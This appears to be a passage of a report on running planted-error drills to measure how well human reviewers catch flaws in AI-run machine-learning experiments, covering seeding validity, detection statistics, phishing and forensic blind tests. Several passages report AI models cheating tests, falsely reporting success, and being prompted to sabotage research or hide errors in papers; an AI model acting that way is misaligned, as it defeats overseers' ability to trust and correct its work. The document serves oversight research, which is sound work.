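People with graduate training in machine learning then checked a sample of 210 pairs, some of them from outside the final collection. For each pair, a validator compared the two proposals without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. The validators accepted 166 of the 210 pairs. The sample contained too many difficult pairs. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the collection is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Only one validator checked each pair, so the estimate also depends on individual judgement.

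At that rate, an organiser who made 20 seeds this way without checking them should expect about three to be bad. In most of the rejected pairs, the edit had changed the method, but the validator thought the new version was a reasonable alternative or that how serious the change was depended on details the proposal didn't give.

Validators rejected the hardest pairs most often. They accepted 93% of the pairs that at least two of three leading AI models had solved, but only 66% of those that all three had missed. So when every reviewer in a drill misses the same seed, the organiser should check whether the seed is valid before blaming the reviewers.

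The blind comparison can do this in advance with little effort. When validators had preferred the original before they knew which version it was, they later accepted 93% of the flaws and called none invalid. They accepted only 63% when they had preferred the altered version. An organiser could show each pair to a colleague who isn't taking part and recheck any seed where the colleague prefers the flawed version. The organiser shouldn't discard it automatically, because the colleague may have missed a good seed.

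Other collections could supply more material. Ebadian and colleagues describe FLAWS and PaperAudit-Bench, which insert errors into scientific papers, and SPOT, which uses real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted. All three test AI models, so their published scores don't show how many of the errors people would find.

### AI systems may make errors that nobody thinks to plant

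All these methods depend on someone's idea of what an error looks like. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two reasons why errors in AI-run research may be different.

AI systems may make "alien mistakes". For example, an AI doing research might design a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and name the file "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the name, it can work out what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer may not think to check it. The information could also leak in subtler ways, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

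The other reason is that training a model on human approval teaches it to avoid the errors that people notice and penalise. Errors that people overlook bring no penalty, and may even earn approval if they make a result look better. The remaining errors are therefore increasingly the ones reviewers are bad at finding. If an organiser models the planted errors on ordinary human slips, reviewers could catch nearly all of them and still miss most of the AI system's errors.

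This is a serious objection, although the evidence for it is limited. Bowkis and colleagues argue mainly from how training works and don't measure how often reviewers miss each kind of error. They also say that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. And if developers reward a model for code that passes reliable tests, as well as for human approval, it should learn to avoid some errors that people would never have spotted.

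Some of the differences are already known well enough to imitate. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on two models from earlier in 2026. In those reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts at such tasks. An organiser could plant a test rewritten to always pass, or a report of a check that never ran.

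The best reply to the objection is to take seeds from the laboratory's own AI-run work, particularly errors that got past a reviewer and came to light only later, for example when another team failed to repeat the result. A real AI system made these errors and at least one person has already missed them, so they are likely to have the qualities that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The organiser can put such an error into a similar experiment and give that experiment to reviewers who weren't involved the first time.

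Late errors will yield few seeds. If a laboratory found 30 late errors in a year and could recover the same share of them as Just and colleagues did, it would have about nine seeds. These would also be harder to detect than the average natural error, because reviewers had caught the easier ones on time. A drill that used only late errors would therefore make reviewers look worse than they are. It would be better to include some errors that reviewers caught promptly, and to report the hit rate for each group separately. The organiser also needs to add new errors whenever the laboratory changes its AI system.

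However, if reviewers and everyone who later uses the results consistently overlook some kind of error, it will be missing from the laboratory's records and from every drill based on them. The laboratory may find some of these errors by choosing a few approved experiments at random and having someone rebuild them from scratch. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. This could reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of, but the errors an AI system hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by mistake.

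## Calculating detection rates and undiscovered errors

Harlan Mills's method uses the results of a drill to estimate how many natural errors a piece of work contains, including those nobody has found. It assumes that reviewers find natural errors at the same rate as planted ones.

### Mills's estimate

Suppose an organiser plants 20 errors in a codebase. The reviewers find 12 of them, along with 18 natural errors. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so if they find natural errors equally often, 18 is 60% of the total. The total is then 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30, which leaves 12 undiscovered. If the reviewers find *s* of *S* planted errors and *n* natural ones, the formula is:

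estimated natural errors = *n* × *S* ÷ *s*

Somebody has to confirm that the natural errors are real. If four of the 18 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 30 to about 23.

Twenty planted errors are too few to measure the hit rate accurately. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One simple way to calculate it is to add two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses, which corrects for most of the distortion in small samples. The adjusted hit rate is *p* = (*s* + 2) ÷ (*S* + 4), and the interval is:

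*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*S* + 4))

For 12 out of 20, *p* is 14 ÷ 24, or 58%, and the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers found 18 natural errors, so the total number of natural errors is about 23 if their true detection rate is 78% and about 47 if it is 39%. The next table shows how this range narrows when the organiser plants more errors and the reviewers still find 60% of them and 18 natural ones.

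| Planted errors | Found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Implied natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 22 to 58 |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 23 to 47 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 25 to 39 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 26 to 36 |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 27 to 34 |

These ranges are still too narrow, because chance also affects how many natural errors the reviewers find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, describes a calculation that allows for both kinds of chance. With 20 planted errors, it gives a range of about 21 to 52. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) worked out confidence limits for Mills's method, including for tests whose length isn't fixed in advance.

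When an organiser plants only a few errors, finding one more of them can change the estimate substantially. With five planted errors and 18 natural errors found, the estimated total number of natural errors is 45 if reviewers find two of the planted errors, 30 if they find three and about 23 if they find four. If they find none, the formula gives no estimate.

### When planted errors are easier to find

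Planting more errors reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones. The 18 natural errors they found would then be 30% of 60, so 42 would remain undiscovered instead of the estimated 12. Planting 2,000 errors would give a very precise estimate of 30 natural errors, which is half the true total.

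In the 1980s, the software reliability researcher John Musa and his colleagues objected to Mills's method on the grounds that planted errors were much easier to find than natural ones, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). If the planted errors are instead unusually hard to find, as some handwritten faults seem to have been, the estimate of undiscovered errors will be too high.

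The planted errors can vary in difficulty, as long as they have the same mix of easy and hard errors as the natural ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* illustrates this with an invented program that has 1,900 natural errors, 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. The organiser plants 100 errors in the same proportions. The tester finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which comes to 29 planted errors and 551 natural ones. Mills's formula gives 551 ÷ 0.29 = 1,900, the correct total, even though the tester found no hard errors. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the tester would have found 40 of them, and the estimate would have been about 1,380.

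Nobody knows what mix of easy and hard errors remains undiscovered, so it is sensible to estimate the total under several assumptions. In the first example, an organiser might report about 30 natural errors if reviewers find them as often as the planted ones, and about 60 if they find them half as often.

### Two reviewers instead of planted errors

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of undiscovered errors without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. To estimate errors, an organiser has two people review the same work separately and compares what they found.

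Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. His ten errors are therefore about half of the total, so there are about 20. Together they have found 16 different errors, and about four remain. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, the formula is:

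estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

This is really the same calculation as Mills's, with the first reviewer's errors in place of the planted ones. The estimate is unreliable when the two lists have few errors in common, and the formula fails if they have none. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman always gives an answer and is more accurate for small numbers:

estimated total = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

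In this example, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 19.4 errors in total. The usual 95% interval runs from about 14 to 25, but the lower end is impossible because the reviewers have already found 16 errors. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, recommend calculating the interval by computer simulation instead. For data with 12 cases on both lists and 146 on only one, the usual interval was 300 to 769, while their preferred method gave 360 to 941. An organiser who uses the usual interval could therefore badly underestimate how many errors might remain.

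The precision of the estimate depends largely on how many errors both reviewers find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a program that probably has about 150 errors. If each reviewer finds about 45, they should have about 13 in common, and the estimate will typically be off by about 30. An organiser can calculate this beforehand to decide whether the exercise is worth the reviewers' time.

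### Errors that both reviewers miss

Capture-recapture usually underestimates the total number of errors because some errors are hard for everyone to find. The two reviewers find mostly the same easy errors, and when their lists overlap this much, the formula gives a total only slightly higher than the number they have already found.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, used simulations to measure the bias. In one set, a document had 30 errors, and each of two reviewers had a 72% chance of finding an easy error and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. When all 30 errors were easy, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was exactly right. It was 27% too low when 10 errors were hard, and 53% too low when 20 were.

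The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only the data and the other only the statistics, they will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. Capture-recapture is therefore unsuitable when the organiser gives each reviewer a different procedure, as in the experiments with "scenarios". Reviewers also need to hand in their lists before discussing the work. Two reviewers who rely on the same AI system to explain the code may well miss the same errors even if they never speak.

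Planted errors can help reveal this problem. Suppose two reviewers are tested on the same 20 planted errors and each misses eight. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about three in common (40% of 40% of 20). If they have seven in common, they probably have similar blind spots, and a capture-recapture estimate of the natural errors is likely to be too low.

### How capture-recapture performed in software inspections

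The best test of the method, by Briand and colleagues, used data from experiments at a NASA centre, where software professionals had separately inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors each. For every possible team of two or more people who had read the same document, the researchers combined the members' results and compared the team's estimate with the true number of errors.

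With two inspectors, the standard formula's median estimate was 45% too low, and two other common methods were 36% and 52% too low. In 27 of the 139 possible pairs, the inspectors found none of the same errors, so the standard formula gave no estimate. With three inspectors, the three methods were still 28% to 34% too low.

Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four reviewers and a method called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it estimates the total number of errors by taking the number of different errors found and adding (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* times the number that only one reviewer found, where *k* is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 20 different errors, including eight that were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 20 + ¾ × 8 = 26. The method adds more when more errors were found only once,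 because there are then probably others that nobody has found.

The method's estimates were usually too low, so the researchers tried scaling up each document's estimate using the average bias on the other documents. For two inspectors, this correction roughly tripled the variance of the standard formula's estimates. Very low estimates remained low, while roughly correct ones became much too high.

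An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a company that inspects a document again unless the first inspection found at least 57% of its errors. If inspectors find 20 of 30 errors and the method estimates a total of 24, the company will correctly accept the document. In their simulations, Chapman's formula was the best of six methods for making this decision with two inspectors, and it was better than never inspecting a second time. But an estimate that is too low can make a company stop too early. If the inspectors had found only 16 of the 30 errors and the estimate were still 24, the company would calculate that they had found 67% and accept the document, although they had found only 53%.

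Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining errors. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, reported that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed practical experience with these methods. An organiser with only two reviewers should treat the result as a probable minimum. A high estimate can show that many errors remain, but a low one is weak evidence that the work is sound.

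### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

Mills's method and capture-recapture estimate how many errors are left in the work. To assess the reviewers themselves, an organiser also has to score sound work, because sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) both depend on the false-alarm rate:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Most spreadsheets have a function for this, such as NORM.S.INV in Excel. A positive *c* means she wants strong evidence before reporting a flaw, and a negative *c* means she reports flaws readily.

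Suppose Carla and Dan each review 200 experiments, 20 of which contain a planted error.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors reported** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| **Sound experiments reported** | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| ***z*(hit rate)** | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| ***z*(false-alarm rate)** | −1.64 | −0.52 |
| **Sensitivity (*d′*)** | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| **Criterion (*c*)** | 0.6 | −0.3 |

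Dan found three more errors than Carla but also raised 45 more false alarms, so an organiser who scored only the planted errors would mistake him for the better reviewer. If Carla kept the same sensitivity and reported 30% of sound experiments, as Dan does, she would find about 95% of the errors. To help Carla find more errors, a manager could therefore ask her to report weaker suspicions, while Dan probably needs to get better at judging his suspicions.

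However, the difference in sensitivity (*d′*) is about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in criterion is about 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.25, which is much stronger evidence. This drill shows fairly clearly that Dan reports flaws more readily than Carla, but it doesn't show who is more sensitive.

The formulas don't work if a reviewer finds every planted error or raises no false alarms, because *z* is infinite at 100% and 0%. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of items. A reviewer who finds 20 out of 20 then has a detection rate of 20.5 ÷ 21, or about 98%. An organiser who makes this correction for one reviewer should make it for all of them.

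To avoid counting undiscovered natural errors as false alarms, the organiser can include some experiments that a colleague has already rebuilt from scratch and calculate the false-alarm rate only from those.

### How many planted errors an individual score needs

Even a correct calculation may say little about a reviewer if it uses only a few items. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how the reliability of a score (the share of its variation that isn't luck) changes when a test becomes longer. If a test has a reliability of *r*, a test with *k* times as many similar items has a reliability of:

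*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises it to 0.67, and doubling it again raises it to 0.8. The gains get smaller because chance has less effect on the scores of a longer test. The formula predicted reliability well in the airport data that Buser and colleagues analysed.

At that airport, a screener's score reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 projected threats, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. A reviewer who meets two planted errors a month would need more than four years to see 100. After one year she would have seen 24, for which the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would then be due to chance.

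Reaching 0.8, the usual minimum for decisions that affect someone's job, would take about 170 planted errors, or seven years. By then, both the reviewer's ability and the AI system she checks would probably have changed.

The number of planted errors needed depends on how much reviewers differ, so the figure of 100 isn't a general rule. Suppose reviewers find 60% of planted errors on average, and each reviewer gets a random selection of them. If the reviewers' true hit rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about 54 planted errors each would give a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is only five points, they would need about 220 each. An organiser can measure reliability directly by comparing random halves of each reviewer's results, as Buser and colleagues did. The correlation between the halves gives the reliability of half the test, and the Spearman-Brown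 formula with *k* = 2 converts this to the reliability of the whole test.

We can also use reliability to calculate a margin of error for one person's score. The standard error is the standard deviation of everyone's scores multiplied by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the reliability. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so a reviewer who scores 60% could plausibly have a true score from about 49% to 71%.

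### When to report only group results

Hofer and Schwaninger strongly recommend combining enough data before judging an individual screener. Most laboratories will therefore report results only for the whole team, because no single reviewer will see enough planted errors.

Ranking individual reviewers would be misleading even if they were all equally good. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a true hit rate of exactly 60% and each receive 20 planted errors. The chance that at least one reviewer will find eight or fewer is about 69%, and the chance that at least one will find 16 or more is about 65%. A manager could easily conclude from such scores that one reviewer was twice as good as another, even though the difference was entirely due to chance.

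Team results become useful much sooner than individual results. Ten reviewers who each meet two planted errors a month produce 240 results in a year. If they find 60%, the 95% interval is about 54% to 66%. This calculation assumes that the 240 results are independent, which is wrong if all ten people review the same 24 errors, because one unusually hard error would lower everybody's score.

In that case, the organiser should calculate a hit rate for each planted error and measure how much the rates vary. If the rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 30 ÷ √24, or about six points. The interval then becomes about 47% to 73%, roughly twice as wide. Showing the same errors to more people would barely narrow it, so the organiser would need to plant more kinds of errors.

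### Comparing two periods or two kinds of error

An organiser may want to know whether reviewers improved after training. Suppose a team finds 12 of 20 planted errors in spring and 15 of 20 in autumn, an increase from 60% to 75%. To calculate an approximate interval for the change, the organiser can add one hit and one miss to each period and use this formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the adjusted hit rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the adjusted numbers of planted errors:

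(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

The interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 41, so the team may have improved greatly or become worse. The organiser would need about 150 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 60% to 75%.

The autumn errors might also have been easier. To control for this, the organiser can prepare two sets of errors and randomly divide the reviewers into two groups. One group gets set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the other gets them in the opposite order. Any difference in difficulty then affects both periods equally, provided the groups don't discuss the errors. The organiser should also compare false alarms, in case only the reviewers' criterion for flagging an error has changed.

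Comparisons between kinds of error often use even smaller numbers. Reviewers might find four of five data leaks but only one of five badly chosen metrics. If both kinds were equally easy to find, a difference of 60 percentage points or more would still occur by chance about one time in five. Having 20 people review the same five leaks would give the organiser good evidence about those five, but much weaker evidence about leaks in general.

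The risk of a false conclusion grows when the organiser compares many kinds of flaw. Eleven kinds make 55 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, two or three of those pairs would appear to differ even if reviewers were equally good at finding every kind. The organiser should choose one or two comparisons before the drill and plant enough different errors to make them reliably. If another large difference appears, the next drill can test it with new errors.

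## What to tell reviewers, and how to use their results

A hit rate is useful only if reviewers treat planted errors much as they treat natural ones, and what the organiser tells them can affect whether they do. The organiser has to decide whether to tell reviewers about the drill, whether to tell them when it will happen, how soon to give them their results, and whether their scores will affect them personally.

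### Telling reviewers that a drill exists

Giving reviewers a general notice about planted errors months in advance probably changes their ordinary work very little, especially if the organiser ignores the first few weeks of results. The case for complete secrecy is that reviewers who know about planted errors may search harder than usual, which would make the hit rate too high. But the radiologists in the Boston study had agreed to take part and still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

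Planting errors without telling reviewers can have serious consequences. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four patches (proposed changes to code) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They meant each patch to contain a subtle flaw, and they used false names and asked nobody's permission. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later investigated, and one of the researchers reproduced its findings (Lu (2021), in *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering*).

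The kernel's reviewers stopped three of the patches. They accepted the fourth, which was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. One reviewer took the sender for a beginner and spent time explaining how to fix the patch. This especially angered the board, because reviewers' time is the project's scarcest resource.

The worst damage came later, in April 2021, when the same research group sent some poor patches in good faith and many developers assumed they were another trick. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work, and developers rechecked 435 earlier changes. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 people helped. The university suspended the research, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

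The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. Catching three flawed patches out of three is weak evidence for that, since the true hit rate could still be as low as 29%. The recheck was more informative. It found 39 changes that needed fixing, and other developers had already found faults in another 25. So at least 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total, had originally passed review, and nearly all came from people who were trying to help.

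In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This is a real difficulty, but they could have asked a few leaders in confidence. When Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, they accepted that community leaders should know about such work beforehand and approve its goals and methods. The leaders could also have told everyone that a test would take place sometime in the next year.

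A laboratory's managers can authorise a drill for their own staff, but not for reviewers elsewhere, such as collaborators at a university or volunteers on a public software project. The organiser should ask those reviewers for their consent or leave them out.

### Telling reviewers when it will happen

An announced session is fair and easy to organise, and it shows what reviewers can do when they are trying. It is usually enough for training. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that companies should replace surprise phishing tests with announced drills. Its example is an email that is labelled as phishing and asks the reader to report it. This gives staff practice in reporting and lets the company measure how quickly they do it, but it can't show whether they would recognise a real attack.

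To measure reviewers' ordinary work, the organiser has to hide the dates of the tests. Forensic laboratories use both declared and blind tests. Accreditation requires declared proficiency tests, but *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* points out that these can't test the whole system because analysts know about them. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore began to add blind tests in 2015. It doesn't hide the programme itself. In a press release, the Center (2016) said that analysts in five sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test.

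The center's quality division makes up each case and knows the expected answer. Before starting, its staff studied how evidence normally reaches each section so they could submit the fake cases the same way. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, case managers act as a buffer between the people who request analyses and the analysts. An analyst is therefore less likely to discover that a request is fake.

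From 2015 to 2018, the center submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests, or about 6% of those completed. The true share could be higher, because some analysts may have suspected a test without saying so. Still, the results show that people can know about a programme for years without recognising most of its tests.

The blood alcohol section had received 317 blind cases by July 2018. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five known concentrations. The alcohol-free samples let the center count false alarms.

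The center uses the results to check its policies and procedures as well as its analysts. A wrong answer might come from a mislabelled tube or an unclear instruction, which retraining the analyst would not fix. The results also give courts an error rate for the laboratory's work.

Scoring can still be difficult when reviewers say they aren't sure. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, hosted a talk about 51 blind firearms cases from 2015 to 2021, in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. None of their 570 conclusions was unsatisfactory, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Reviewers of experiments will sometimes give such answers too, so an organiser should decide beforehand how to score them, and report them separately.

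### How soon to reveal the result

The largest body of evidence on undeclared tests of staff comes from simulated phishing. An employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and usually shows anyone who falls for one a page of advice. This advice has had disappointing results, although teaching people at the moment they fail seems sensible.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half did worse, with 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of emails) compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) in the half without training.

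*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that training had a small benefit, reducing the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The study followed 19,789 employees of a Californian health system through eight monthly tests. Staff who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. Failure rates varied far more with the choice of email, from 1.8% for the easiest to 30.8% for a fake message about holiday policy.

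A shorter experiment gave better results. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Among people who fell for at least one, 7.9% of those who heard nothing about their mistake fell for all three (ten people), compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page immediately (one person) and none of those who were told by email the next morning. These counts are small, but they suggest that feedback can wait a day without losing its value.

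The time between tests may help explain why the three experiments disagree. The emails came roughly every two weeks in the experiment with the clearest benefit, every month in the health system, and every two months where training seemed to do harm. Lain and colleagues suggest that failing a test mainly reminds people to be alert, and that the alertness fades. The companies, emails and training pages also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

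The newest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive. It analysed 17 fake-email campaigns at an American university, involving 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap probably exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this in two ways, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

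Everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the click. The researchers also found almost no increase after pages that combined an emotional appeal with instructions for reporting. But the university used emotional appeals only with emails that aroused curiosity, and people who clicked on those emails were less likely to click again anyway.

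### Why the training failed, and how reviewers differ

Many people don't read the advice. In the health system, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of training sessions, depending on the kind of page. In interviews at the Swiss company, even people who had fallen for every email said they already knew the rules. They had been busy and hadn't thought about phishing, so a page of rules would do little to help them.

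The page may also have reassured people. Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete answers. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some people interviewed in the later experiment had mistaken the test for a real attack that the company's software had stopped, so they would have learned that clicking is harmless.

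Feedback should be more useful to reviewers than to office staff. Looking for errors is a reviewer's job, while most people read email to do something else. Reviewers can also spend half an hour going through a missed error with a colleague. And they sometimes miss errors because they lack knowledge, as did many of the programmers who missed the use of MD5. In the health system, people who completed an interactive exercise had about 19% lower odds of failing later tests, but they had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

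Reviewers are just as likely to be busy, though, and trained reviewers at the BMJ lost their advantage within six months. The phishing results are therefore a good reason not to rely on an automatic "you missed one" message, but they don't show that a proper debrief would fail.

Simulated phishing also teaches only the people who fail, so most staff learn nothing from a given test, although 56% of those in the health system failed at least one of the eight tests. A drill organiser can avoid this by showing the answer to every reviewer, including those who found the error. Telling people when they are right may also help. In the 15-month experiment, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

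When a drill is meant to measure reviewers, the organiser should reveal a planted error only after everyone who will see it has finished their review. Unlike a baggage screener, a reviewer can usually wait a few days to be told, provided nobody uses the experiment in the meantime.

### Whether scores should affect reviewers personally

The evidence that personal consequences improve detection is weak, though they might make reviewers take the drill seriously and help managers find those who need support. In the six-week experiment, some employees who failed received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. They did better than people who heard nothing, but no better overall than people who received training without a threat. The compulsory training made no measurable difference to those who had to take it. Other employees were promised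 a box of chocolates for reporting phishing, and they reported no more than anyone else.

The security chief at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied wanted tougher penalties for people who kept clicking. The university had no such penalties during the study, so the study couldn't test whether they would have worked.

Penalties also distort the measurement, because a reviewer who fears blame may flag work on weaker evidence and so flag more work that is correct. In a laboratory, an individual reviewer's score usually depends too much on luck to justify a penalty.

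It is therefore better to keep individual scores away from managers and out of appraisals. The health system told its staff that their results would not affect their employment. One or two people outside the management line can keep a laboratory's individual results, privately show each reviewer their own, and give managers only team figures.

An extreme score may still need attention. If a reviewer finds two of 20 planted errors when her colleagues find 60% on average, bad luck is not a reasonable explanation, because a typical reviewer would do that badly only about once in 200,000 drills. She may have had harder errors, too little time or no access to the code. The organiser should tell reviewers beforehand that such a score will lead to a private conversation and an offer of help.

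A notice to reviewers could cover all four decisions in a few sentences:

> Between March and November, some of the experiments you review will contain errors that we have planted. We won't say which ones or how many. We will tell you about each one within ten working days of your review, whether or not you found it. Only Maria will see your individual results, and nobody will use them in appraisals or decisions about pay. We ask you to treat every error as real. If you have reported an error and need to know whether we planted it, Maria will tell you the same day you ask.

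### Problems during the drill

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test instead of the error. The kernel developers ignored one patch from "James Bond" because they already knew the name was false. In a laboratory, reviewers might notice a recent file date or an unfamiliar author. If they find nearly all the planted errors but miss natural ones that are discovered later, they are probably recognising the test. The organiser can process some sound experiments in the same way as the flawed ones, so that reviewers can't use the file date to tell them apart. It also helps to ask reviewers afterwards which errors they recognised as planted, and how. Suppose a reviewer found 14 of 20 planted errors but recognised five of those 14 from the file date. She found nine of the other 15, so her hit rate on convincing errors is 60%, compared with 70% overall.

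Some reviewers will relax after finding a planted error, especially if they know there is one a month. Their miss rate will then be higher just after a find, although the organiser may need to combine a whole team's results to see this. The remedy is to choose experiments at random, so that each has, say, a 5% chance of containing a planted error whatever happened before. Reviewers can also relax for the rest of an experiment once they have found an error in it. They should therefore finish the review before they learn that an error was planted, and some experiments should contain a second one.

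People also warn each other. If reviewers who see an error late in the drill find it much more often than those who see it early, word has probably spread. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* describes a year-long phishing study that divided staff into 30 random groups to make such warnings less likely. A laboratory can give different reviewers different errors, or give everyone the same one within a day or two. It shouldn't forbid reviewers to discuss what they find, because a reviewer who finds a natural error should warn her colleagues.

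A more dangerous problem is that reviewers may assume a natural error is part of the drill. One man interviewed at the Swiss company said he had never received a real phishing email at work, only tests, and he had failed two of those. Physicists at LIGO were tempted to dismiss a signal as a probable injection. The organiser should look for reports that say "presumably planted" and for errors that nobody follows up. Reviewers need a firm rule to treat every error as real until the organiser says otherwise, and a contact who answers quickly. After each drill, the organiser can publish how many of the errors reviewers found were natural.

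Finally, reviewers may come to resent the drill. Google reports that phishing tests make employees feel the security team is tricking them, and that staff flood the team with thousands of needless reports. The people interviewed at the Swiss company were mostly positive, but only 25 of about 200 agreed to an interview, and the company had run such tests for years. Warning signs include complaints and people no longer volunteering their own mistakes. The organiser can reduce resentment by counting drill work as working time, ending each test before anyone spends days on a fake problem, and telling reviewers what the laboratory changed as a result. It is sometimes best to abandon a test, as the company did during the 15-month experiment when a fake email from its chief executive was confusing staff.

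## Running a planted-bug drill on AI-run machine-learning experiments

No AI laboratory seems to have reported planting ordinary bugs in AI-run experiments to test its human reviewers, though some may do so privately. A laboratory that wants to start will have to adapt lessons from airports, airlines and physicists. It can also draw on two proposals for measuring oversight and two small experiments with people who checked an AI's work.

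### The nearest proposals and a small trial

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over a company's research and whether people still oversee it properly. For one, the company would tell an AI system to sabotage research in a sandbox, a closed copy of the normal working environment, and count how many attempts the company's safeguards catch. This is close to a planted-error drill, but it uses deliberate sabotage instead of ordinary mistakes and tests all the company's safeguards together. Chan and colleagues rate the measure's feasibility as low to moderate because the sandbox has to imitate the company's own systems.

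Another measure of oversight that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies is a record of defects. The company would take random samples of AI-written code, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI had helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether they were found during the review or later. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take the most effort of those they recommend.

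Such a record includes only the defects somebody eventually finds, so it can make reviewers look better than they are. It would still be a very useful source of realistic errors for a drill organiser to plant.

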